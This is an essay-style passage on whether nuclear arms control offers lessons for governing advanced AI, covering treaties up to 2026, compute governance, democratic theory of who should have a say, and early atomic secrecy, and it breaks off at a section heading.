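# Comparisons between nuclear arms control and the governance of advanced AI

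## Nuclear arms control, AI governance and how they came to be compared

In nuclear arms control, states agree to limits on the number and types of nuclear weapons they hold, and on testing or using them. AI governance, a newer and looser term, covers the rules, institutions and agreements through which companies and governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers have compared the two for at least a decade, and company heads and diplomats have done so since 2023, mostly because they fear that the most capable AI systems, like nuclear weapons, could kill very large numbers of people far from the country that built them. Those who make the comparison often propose measures based on nuclear precedents, such as an inspectorate, a treaty or a licensing body. Critics reply that the two technologies differ too much for such measures to work.

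### Why fissile material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, and with enough of the right material this chain reaction sustains itself. Physicists call such material fissile, and very little of it occurs in nature. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has very similar chemical and physical properties, so separating the two ("enrichment") is difficult and expensive. A typical power reactor uses uranium that contains 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90 percent or more.

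The other route is plutonium, which forms when uranium sits in a reactor. The chemistry for extracting it from spent fuel is well established, but the fuel is so radioactive that operators need heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment.

The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research arm of the US Congress, divided making a nuclear weapon into three stages and ranked producing the fissile material as the hardest. Terrorists would try to steal or buy highly enriched uranium rather than make it, and the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) similarly describes acquiring enough of it as the most difficult step in building a crude device.

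This bottleneck gives governments a point of control. Enrichment plants and reactors are industrial sites, and inspectors can measure the material that passes through them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that it stays peaceful. Under its system of safeguards, it keeps accounts of nuclear material and inspects facilities to detect diversion to weapons. But the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that the agency has limited ability to verify a country's declared stock independently. It also warns that enrichment technology has already passed illicitly from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran, and that operators can reconfigure a plant that makes reactor fuel to make bomb material instead.

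### Arms control and its neighbours

People often use "arms control" for anything that makes nuclear weapons less dangerous. In the narrower sense, it means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, short of abolishing them. Disarmament means abolishing them, and nonproliferation means trying to stop a weapon or dangerous capability from spreading to those who lack it. Confidence-building measures lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. Examples include the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963 and their 1988 promise to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile.

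The differences matter for AI because proposals that all sound like nuclear policy may otherwise have little in common. A cap on how powerful a system the leading countries may train would be arms control. Keeping advanced chips away from countries that lack them is nonproliferation, and it leaves the leading countries free to race each other.

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) lists the reasons American supporters of arms control give for accepting limits. Monitoring can provide early warning of cheating, knowledge of the other side's forces makes military planning easier, and transparency can reduce an opponent's incentive to attack first. Critics answer that the United States keeps its word while others do not, and gives up flexibility in return for a promise. According to the report, the Cold War treaties rarely forced either side to change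 its planned forces much, but the negotiations were often one of the few channels through which the two governments talked.

The table gives the main agreements by the year in which negotiators finished them. "Strategic" weapons are, roughly, the long-range ones.

| Year | Agreement | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water |
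| 1968 | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 | States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them; nuclear-armed parties will help with peaceful uses and pursue disarmament |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement and Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | US and Soviet limits on some strategic weapons and on missile defences; the US left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |
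| 1979 | SALT II | Further limits on strategic weapons; never ratified |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No US or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles; the US withdrew in 2019 |
| 1991 | START | Reductions in US and Soviet strategic weapons |
| 2010 | New START | At most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for the US and Russia; expired in February 2026 |
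| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Parties will never develop, acquire or possess nuclear weapons; the US has not signed |

### The state of nuclear arms control in 2026

Nuclear arms control, sometimes held up as a model for AI, is itself in decline. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, lapsed on 5 February 2026. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that this left the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty's verification (gathering and judging evidence of whether each side complied) had broken down years earlier. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he promised to respect the caps. In 2025 he offered to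 keep to them for one more year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not commit to this.

The American objection was mainly about China. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News in *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He pointed to China's unconstrained build-up and to Russia's tactical weapons. Russian officials countered that Britain and France should then be included as well. China's reluctance is understandable, since the same article gives estimates of about 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and a projected 1,000 or so for China by 2030. American worry is also understandable, given a projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, which Kroenig and Marine (2026) cite in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*.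 They argue that treaties between two powers no longer suit a world with three major nuclear powers.

The NPT, by contrast, remains in force and has 191 parties. They meet about every five years to review it, and on 22 May 2026 their conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) traces the final breakdown to a disputed paragraph on Iran. The conference president had already cut much of the stronger language on disarmament from his fourth draft, but still did not put the draft forward for adoption. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the refusal of the five recognised nuclear powers to talk seriously about disarmament. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded the parties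 that their legal obligations still stand. They meet again in 2031.

A small step in the other direction came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), noted that their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, and The Korea Times, in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), noted that it gave no timetable. If the talks happen, they may well produce confidence-building measures, but arms control would be much harder to achieve.

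### What advanced AI consists of, and what governing it can mean

"Advanced AI" here means the most capable current general systems and the more capable ones that their developers aim to build. Developers need three main inputs. Compute is the processing power supplied by specialised chips, data is the text, images and other material a system learns from, and algorithms are the procedures by which it learns. During training, the chips repeatedly process the data and adjust an enormous set of numbers to improve the system's outputs. The trained model consists of these numbers, called model weights, so anyone who copies them has the model.

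Of the inputs to advanced AI, chips most resemble uranium, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that advocates of "compute governance" rely on this similarity, since data and algorithms can't be controlled in the same way. She reports that these advocates also see limits to the comparison, because chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect than uranium, and model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Stealing a warhead takes it from its owner, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and can pass on any number of further copies without needing the chips that trained it.

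States made the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

A country can generate nuclear electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so an inspector who finds either has reason to be suspicious. AI has no similar line between peaceful and dangerous uses. A system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and an inspector could not tell from the chips or the weights which use its owner intended.

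In the weakest form of AI governance, a company writes its own safety rules and decides whether to follow them. Governments can set standards, require risk assessments, hold developers liable for harm or restrict the export of chips. States can also agree on shared principles, such as those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, issue joint declarations or, at the strongest end, sign treaties with inspections. Much of this does not derive from nuclear history. Hatz points out, for example, that the European Union's AI Act borrows from product-safety law. Nuclear models dominate a narrower set of proposals, those about global catastrophe and international security.

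### How the comparison spread

Researchers have made the comparison since at least 2015, when Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to prevent nuclear catastrophe before anyone had built a bomb. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement, quoted by Klyman and Piliero, that called for making it "a global priority" to lower the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and put this danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compares how serious the dangers are, without claiming that AI works like a bomb or that the remedies for one would suit the other.

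In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international body similar to the IAEA. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for an equivalent of the agency. Klyman and Piliero recount that Altman also suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Unlike the IAEA, the commission regulates nuclear plants within one country, so a government could copy it without its rivals' agreement.

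By 2026 the two subjects were also being discussed together because armed forces may adopt AI around their nuclear weapons. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the treaty model of the superpower era can work among three nuclear peers. It hopes to use the diplomatic interest in AI to revive cooperation on nuclear risks, and to apply lessons from AI to nuclear weapons. The centre also disputes a common reason for pessimism, the speed of AI progress. It argues that an agreement on military uses depends on how fast armed forces can absorb a new tool, and that they are slow. This argument is weaker for companies, which can release a new model to the public as soon as they have finished it.

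### What an analogy is good for

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has made the fullest survey of how scholars use the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that paired nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", then searched their reference lists for more. She included 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that argued only for extending existing treaties or law to cover particular uses of AI.

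She sorts them by the problem they address. One group covers the early years of a transformative technology, especially the 1940s, and the debate over whether scientists can or should keep dangerous knowledge secret. Another covers strategy between rival powers. Writers in this group tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, like electricity. A third, large group covers international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is its most popular model, and verification is a constant concern. The last group, which is the most optimistic, covers domestic regulation and draws on the rules for nuclear power, such as requiring a developer to demonstrate that certain risks fall below a set threshold before going ahead.

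Nearly all these writers know the standard objections, and many state them at length. Hatz mainly argues that the objections overlook many of the analogy's uses. It can supply concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, reworked mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into a theory of how states might deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. The analogy can also supply warnings, since planners can learn what to avoid from nuclear policies that failed or that succeeded for reasons absent from AI. And it can widen the range of options people are willing to discuss. Governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority, so a comparable plan for AI is at least not unthinkable. These uses don't require AI to resemble nuclear technology as closely as copying an institution would.

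Klyman and Piliero's own article partly supports her view. They conclude that the nuclear playbook will fail for AI, and they reject an inspectorate. But the precedents they recommend include a confidence-building measure from the middle of the Cold War, the 1972 agreement that set rules of conduct for the American and Soviet navies to help avoid incidents at sea.

This defense of the analogy is so broad that it is hard to say what finding would count against it, because any similarity can be treated as a model and any difference as a warning. A misleading analogy can also supply concepts, and these may do harm. Officials who think of AI as a bomb, for example, may overlook the dangers of its ordinary commercial use. Hatz's method cannot settle this, because she collected works by people who already thought nuclear history worth studying and excluded general critiques that did not engage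 with a nuclear case.

A review of 43 works can map what scholars argue without showing that they are right, and agreement among them is weak evidence when so many draw on the same few episodes. Hatz relays the warning that nuclear history is a single case, so no one can observe what would have happened if statesmen had chosen differently. Her claim about wider options is the hardest to check from papers alone because it concerns what people in government think. Testing it would take evidence from officials about what they were prepared to consider before and after someone brought up the IAEA.

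## The argument that everyone endangered should have a say

Many calls for international control of nuclear weapons or AI rest on the moral argument that people whom a technology could kill should have some say over whether and how others build it. The argument requires only that a decision made in one place could do grave harm everywhere, so it can apply to AI even if AI doesn't work like a bomb. Political theorists call the argument's central idea the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

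Four premises are involved:

1. A decision by one country or company can seriously harm people everywhere.
2. People whom a decision could seriously harm have a claim to a say in it.
3. The deciding country's own institutions give foreigners no such say.
4. The decision depends partly on values, and experts have no special authority about values.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 together imply that no state should make the decision alone. Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that experts shouldn't make it alone, so officials, workers, churches, campaigners and ordinary citizens should be involved too. These conclusions are separate, though people often treat them as one. A panel of physicists from every country could set rules for the whole world without including anyone who isn't a physicist, and a national referendum would include ordinary citizens but no foreigners.

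The claim to a say is appealing because, as Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, people without one are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. But "a say" could mean a vote, a veto or merely a hearing, and much of the disagreement is about which.

### What a national calculation leaves out

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a government is considering a project with a 1 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 1 percent of 8.2 billion, or 82 million. If the country has 340 million people, about as many as the United States, its share is 3.4 million, or about 4 percent. A government that counts only its own citizens therefore leaves out about 96 percent of the harm. If all the benefits go to its citizens, it will approve projects with as little as about 1/24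 of the benefit needed to justify the danger to the world.

A company's calculation could be far more lopsided. A firm with 5,000 employees would have 50 expected deaths among its staff.

The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. Expected deaths are also a crude measure, because they treat a 1 percent chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of 82 million people, although extinction would also prevent all later generations. Still, the example shows why a rational but selfish government would take too much risk. It doesn't prove that foreigners must take part in the decision, because a conscientious government could count their deaths without consulting them.

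### The manifesto of 1955

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk called "Man's Peril" on 23 December 1954. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he drew on the testimony of scientists and military strategists and thought the first step towards averting the danger was an authoritative statement of scientific opinion. That statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), appeared the following July with the signatures of Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and scholars. It led to the Pugwash movement of scientists.

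In the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the signatories wrote as members of the human species rather than of any nation or creed, and claimed that "All, equally, are in peril". They cited a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, which had dropped radioactive dust on Japanese fishermen, and said nobody knew how widely such dust might spread. They reported that the best authorities agreed a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, though none said this was certain.

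The signatories concluded from this that abolishing war would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added a note that everyone should agree to these limitations and that they should be in everyone's interests, which is very close to the all-affected principle. The signatories welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons only as a first step, because they expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime.

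The Russell–Einstein Manifesto invited scientists and ordinary people to endorse a resolution urging governments to settle their disputes peacefully, but it didn't ask for a vote for those in danger, or for an institution where they could speak. It also relied on expertise, saying that the general public had not realised what a nuclear war would involve, while "the men who know most are the most gloomy". This is consistent with its appeal to the public, because experts can warn people without governing them. But an appeal to experts works only while they broadly agree, and it gives the public no way to object when the experts are reassuring and wrong.

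### Why not leave it to the experts?

Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist, saw early how hard it would be to involve the public. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes a 1953 essay in which he called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". In 1985 he published *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, a reply to those who conclude that experts should take over, and gave a shortened version as a lecture in Chile.

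In that lecture, *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) calls rule by a qualified elite "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which he means the will to pursue the public good. Dahl thinks nuclear weapons provide the best case for guardianship, because few policies are so complex and none could affect so many people, but he argues that even this case fails.

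Setting nuclear policy requires moral understanding. Policymakers have to decide whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, how much risk of one to accept for the sake of deterrence, whether and when to use the weapons, what to aim them at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Training in physics or strategy does not equip anyone to answer these questions, and Dahl suspects that it may dull the moral sense. America's Catholic bishops are an example of what people outside universities and laboratories can contribute. Their pastoral letter of 1983 rejected any deliberate start to a nuclear war, and Dahl credits them with prompting many citizens to think seriously about such questions for the first time.

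Specialists are ignorant of fields other than their own, and their advice often depends on unproven assumptions about how the world works. When the United States decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to smaller missiles with one warhead each. Dahl also mentions that in 1982 the warning centre of America's aerospace defence command still had no reliable emergency power supply.

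These are anecdotes, and someone could collect as many about foolish voters. Dahl's argument about trade-offs is stronger. Suppose one strategy offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill virtually all Americans. A second strategy offers a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of them. Experts might improve the estimates, but they cannot say which strategy is better, because that depends on one's attitude to risk.

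Dahl supports this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the researchers reworded the same options, most chose the gamble. The change in wording swayed sophisticated respondents as often as naive ones. The result undermines the experts' claim to better judgment, but it also casts doubt on the judgment of voters.

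Dahl accepts that a democracy may delegate authority to specialists, but he objects to surrendering it so completely that the public could recover it only through a revolution. As for virtue, he quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them and habitually do so. That view is also a reason to doubt that a government would keep giving foreign deaths proper weight if foreigners had no way to complain. But Dahl was writing about American citizens and their own government, and he did not argue in the lecture that foreigners should take part.

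People who delegate decisions must still find a way to oversee those who know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law, which governs expert agencies. These agencies know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and they may stray from their original goals. Administrative law sets rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate and which procedures keep the agency accountable. Caputo writes about delegating governance tasks to AI systems, but the rules were developed for human experts, so they should suit a panel of scientists at least as well. However, they assume a legislature and courts above the agency, which countries have, but the world as a whole has no legislature.

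### Secrecy and speed

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of aesthetics, thinks no democracy can govern nuclear weapons. In her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, the subject of Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people annihilate a very large number. In her account, the US Constitution limited war in two ways: Congress had to declare it, and the population had to be willing to fight it. An incoming missile leaves Congress no time to debate, and launching one in return doesn't require an army that might refuse. In *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (Ablow, 2019), she says the technology removes both the population and Congress from the decision because a launch requires only a tiny number of people.

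She also objects to secrecy. Americans usually learn that a president considered using nuclear weapons only decades later, when his papers become public. Scarry (2017), in *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill*, argues that officials give citizens little information, which lets others silence protesters by calling them uninformed. Harvard Magazine cites a 2004 poll in which most Americans put their country's arsenal at 200 nuclear weapons, and gives the true figure ten years later as 7,700. If Scarry is right that people know so little because officials tell them little, the remedy is to tell them more. She suggests that presidents report each year how often they considered a nuclear option.

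In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, the political scientist Sterre van Buuren tests the same claim more systematically. Van Buuren starts from a procedural definition of democracy and compares several views of what nuclear strategy requires. Some fit democracy better than others, but van Buuren concludes that none fits well enough.

Scarry probably attributes too much to nuclear weapons. She points out that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons. But the American wars in Korea and Vietnam were conventional and lasted for years, so missile flight times did not prevent Congress from declaring them.

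The need for speed is also a weaker excuse for excluding people from decisions about AI than from decisions about nuclear weapons. A president might have minutes to respond to an attack, but a company spends months preparing a new system, which leaves time for a hearing, an outside review or even a vote. There might be much less time if a system were already out of control. The need for secrecy is harder to dismiss, because companies guard commercial information, and publishing some of it, especially the model weights, could spread a dangerous capability.

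### Who counts as affected?

The all-affected principle is far older than nuclear weapons or AI. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that all must approve what touches all alike. In Dahl's modern version, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw problems with it. A city might need one electorate for schools and another for zoning. A friend of his in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

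Deciding who is affected can also become circular, because it depends on which options are under consideration, and that depends on who is already taking part. To avoid this, Robert Goodin, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that a decision should include everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect. Almost any decision has some possible outcome that would affect almost anyone, so he arrives at a worldwide electorate that votes on everything.

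Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm. He argues that if people vote purely on their interests, those with no stake will vote at random and won't change the outcome. This is the weakest step in his argument, because people often have strong opinions about matters that don't affect them. A billion voters with a slight interest could also outvote a million whose homes are at stake.

He concedes that a global electorate may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers. His later chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, is more practical. He argues that territorial voting once made sense because people dealt with their neighbours more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty than with anyone else. States and businesses now affect people far away, so distance is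 a poor guide to who should vote together. Even so, he sees a case for letting foreigners vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, and he would leave local governments whatever they can do best.

The worry that nobody can say in advance who is affected is therefore serious for schools or trade, but much less so for a technology that might kill everyone, because everyone is then affected. The principle applies easily to extinction even without Goodin's elaborate definition.

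The case is easy, at least among people now alive. Later generations also have an interest in being born into a habitable world, but they cannot vote. Goodin replies that a democracy must limit what today's majority may do to them, and he suggests that a Commissioner for the Future might enforce those limits.

### A vote, or just protection?

If future people can have protection without a vote, perhaps foreigners can too. Fung and Gray describe several philosophers who take roughly this view. Anna Stilz argues that votes often protect people poorly, since a minority such as the Navajo may be outvoted, and voters in a worldwide electorate may lack the information to vote well. Outsiders' votes could also undermine a group that wants to govern itself by its shared values. Joseph Carens, who writes about immigration, thinks what states decide matters more than who takes part. Laura Valentini,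 who lived in Britain but couldn't vote in the Brexit referendum, thinks she should have had some influence over it because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country. She doesn't think being affected was enough by itself.

On this view, AI developers owe foreigners safety, and sufficiently strict rules would provide it. But someone has to decide how strict the rules should be. For most dangers, a court can correct a bad rule later and order compensation, but no court could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, so influence beforehand is more valuable. That influence doesn't have to be a vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker kinds, such as the right to speak at a public meeting and a duty on decision makers to review how their choices affect others. They also suggest using the principle only as an alarm, so that when a decision harms people who have no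 influence over it, someone investigates.

International bodies usually consist of governments, some of which ignore their own citizens, so a treaty that every state had signed could still leave many of the people in danger without a say. Under the sensible test that Goodin applies to the European Union, a people that hands power to a higher authority still governs itself if that authority responds to its wishes along with those of other peoples. An AI agency that failed this test might take power from voters who had some control and give it to officials whom nobody could remove.

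Supporters of global democracy can reply that accountability takes time. In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) notes that many dismiss a worldwide system of "one person, one vote" as unrealistic, but that the Reform Acts, which widened Britain's franchise, also came very late in the development of British democracy. This is a reason for patience with an imperfect institution, although British reformers already had a Parliament to open up.

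### Where AI differs

*The Right to AI* (2025) argues that the public should be able to deliberate on how developers use data, what goals the algorithms serve and how people can seek redress, because AI systems already influence who gets a loan, who gets into university and what political content people see. These examples make a good case for involving more than experts, but a weaker one for a treaty, since a government can deal with much of this harm at home.

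International discussions of inclusion can also be about access to AI's benefits rather than exposure to its dangers. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024) responds to a United Nations interim report whose first guiding principle was that AI should be governed inclusively, "by and for the benefit of all". The response calls for civil society organisations and people with lived experience to help form the rules, but its comments on this principle are about making AI tools accessible to vulnerable communities. A fair share of AI's benefits would not necessarily give people a say over its risks.

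Those benefits change the externality example. Any security from nuclear weapons goes mainly to the states that own them and their allies, whereas a medicine discovered with AI could help people almost anywhere. The government in the example was 24 times too lenient because its citizens received all the benefits and bore 4 percent of the risk. If they also received only 4 percent of the benefits, the national calculation would give the same answer as a global one. If they received half, the government would still be about 12 times too lenient.

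A decision not to build AI also affects people. Someone with an incurable disease may want developers to go faster, and the all-affected principle gives that person a say too. A worldwide vote might well favour taking the risk.

Private companies also make most of the decisions about AI. Dahl's and Goodin's versions of the principle cover only governments, but Fung and Gray report that most of the other contributors to their volume extend it to companies and other organisations. They open with a billionaire in a Neal Stephenson novel who fires sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas to cool the planet, which helps some countries and harms others. Even a well-run US government might support him if Americans gained overall. Similarly, better national government would not be enough to give foreigners a say over an AI company, but it may be necessary, because a government that cannot control its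 own companies cannot share that control with anyone else.

Carol Gould, another of the contributors, argues that the principle supports giving workers a say in how their firms are run. Employees of AI companies may also see dangers before outsiders do, although their pay gives them a reason to play those dangers down. People outside the companies may have a claim like Valentini's, based on what they contributed. *The Right to AI* lists producing data among its grounds for participation, and people all over the world wrote the text from which AI systems learn.

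The biggest difference is that people dispute how large the danger from AI is. The signatories of 1955 could point to Hiroshima and to the fishermen, but AI has not caused a global catastrophe. The argument depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. If a government values each life at $10 million, again for illustration, a 1 percent risk of extinction would cost its 340 million citizens $34 trillion. Few projects could repay that, so a government that believed the risk was that high would have strong selfish reasons to stop, unless it expected a rival to go ahead anyway.

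If the risk is 0.01 percent, the cost falls to $340 billion for the country and $8.2 trillion for the world. A project worth $1 trillion, all of it to that country, would pass the national test but fail the global one. The externality therefore matters most when the risk is moderate. If the risk is negligible, the project passes both tests, but anyone who believes the risk is that low has rejected the premise that the decision could seriously harm people everywhere.

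Estimating the risk is largely a job for experts, who disagree about it. Someone still has to decide how much evidence of danger to require before restricting a useful technology, and Dahl thought experts had no special authority on judgments of that kind.

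## The first attempts to control the atom, 1939 to 1949

Between 1939 and 1949, people tried to control the atom in two ways. A few physicists first tried to keep the science secret. After American bombs destroyed two Japanese cities, the United States proposed putting the dangerous parts of the technology under an international authority. Neither attempt prevented an arms race, and researchers have studied both for lessons about AI.

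### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, reports that he patented the idea and foresaw its use in explosives by 1934. By 1936 he had persuaded the British authorities to accept the patent and keep it secret.

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium. He published almost at once, despite his worries about the Nazis, and this made the idea of a chain reaction much easier to think of. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard meant to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about the chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the idea within about a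 week.

Szilard kept Fermi from publishing, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. It published papers in *Nature* in March and April 1939, and the second showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of large fission explosions. On the same day a secret meeting on fission took place in Germany, and the German war office started a nuclear project immediately afterwards.

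Szilard had more success later. He stopped Fermi from publishing work on graphite, which reactors can use to slow neutrons, and he stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. The US government eventually began to censor atomic research systematically, partly because of his lobbying. He also helped to start the American bomb programme with the letter about uranium that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939.

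Katja Grace studied Szilard to check a popular story that he foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, published her findings. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2015), she used primary and secondary sources and two interviews, and nobody had separately vetted her conclusions. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, she and Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, discussed what Szilard hoped to achieve with his patent. Hatz summarises Grace's conclusion as being that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success. His efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

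Germany never built a bomb, but it is hard to say how much credit Szilard deserves for that. The French papers came out despite his efforts. Soviet scientists also published data on graphite, though the countries that would have gained most from it seem not to have noticed. The episode does show that a single refusal can defeat voluntary secrecy, even when only a handful of laboratories have to agree. AI research involves far more people, and many of them publish routinely.

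### How fast the secrets leaked

Government secrecy was much stricter, but Soviet spies still got through it. Ord describes how John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's atomic research in September 1941, at about the time American scientists received it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. Secrecy itself could also reveal information, as in 1940, when Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals.

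Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He uses this to criticise some people's proposal to build more powerful AI systems first and sort out safety just before they reach general intelligence. He argues that even with security as good as Los Alamos had, rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for safety, so developers should do safety research alongside the rest of their work.

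Ord's evidence comes from more than one country, since all five major powers of the Second World War tried to make a bomb. But only the Soviet Union spied successfully on this scale, and it had unusual advantages. It already had a network of agents, and many of its recruits were communists helping a wartime ally. Ord concedes this but guesses that spying will remain very effective.

A bigger difficulty is that the United States kept its lead even after its secrets were stolen. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years, yet its first test came four years after the American one. Scientific work made up only 8 percent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, while separating uranium isotopes took about 60 percent. The Soviet Union still had to build its own plants. In AI, a rival that stole an algorithm would still need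 the chips to use it on a large scale, so Ord's warning applies best to rivals that are already well equipped, and to the theft of model weights.

Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was possible. Governments hesitated to spend enormous sums on something that might never work, and the Soviet government expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that a bomb could work. AI companies can hardly keep this kind of secret, since they reveal what is possible whenever they release a product.

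### Bohr's appeals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr opposed scientific secrecy because he thought science should be open and rise above national disputes. In 1944 he made a political case for openness to the two leaders who controlled the bomb project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the most detailed study of this period written with AI in mind, describes his meetings with Winston Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over international control, since he saw no other way to avoid an arms race. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but it did not explain how anyone would inspect factories or what would happen to existing ones.

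Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had impressed the president, but Roosevelt, who disliked disagreeing with people to their faces, had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

By then Soviet spies had known for two years that Britain and America were working on a bomb. Telling Stalin that the project existed would have given away very little and might have earned some trust. Nobody tried, so it is impossible to know whether he would have responded.

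### An authority to own the dangerous parts

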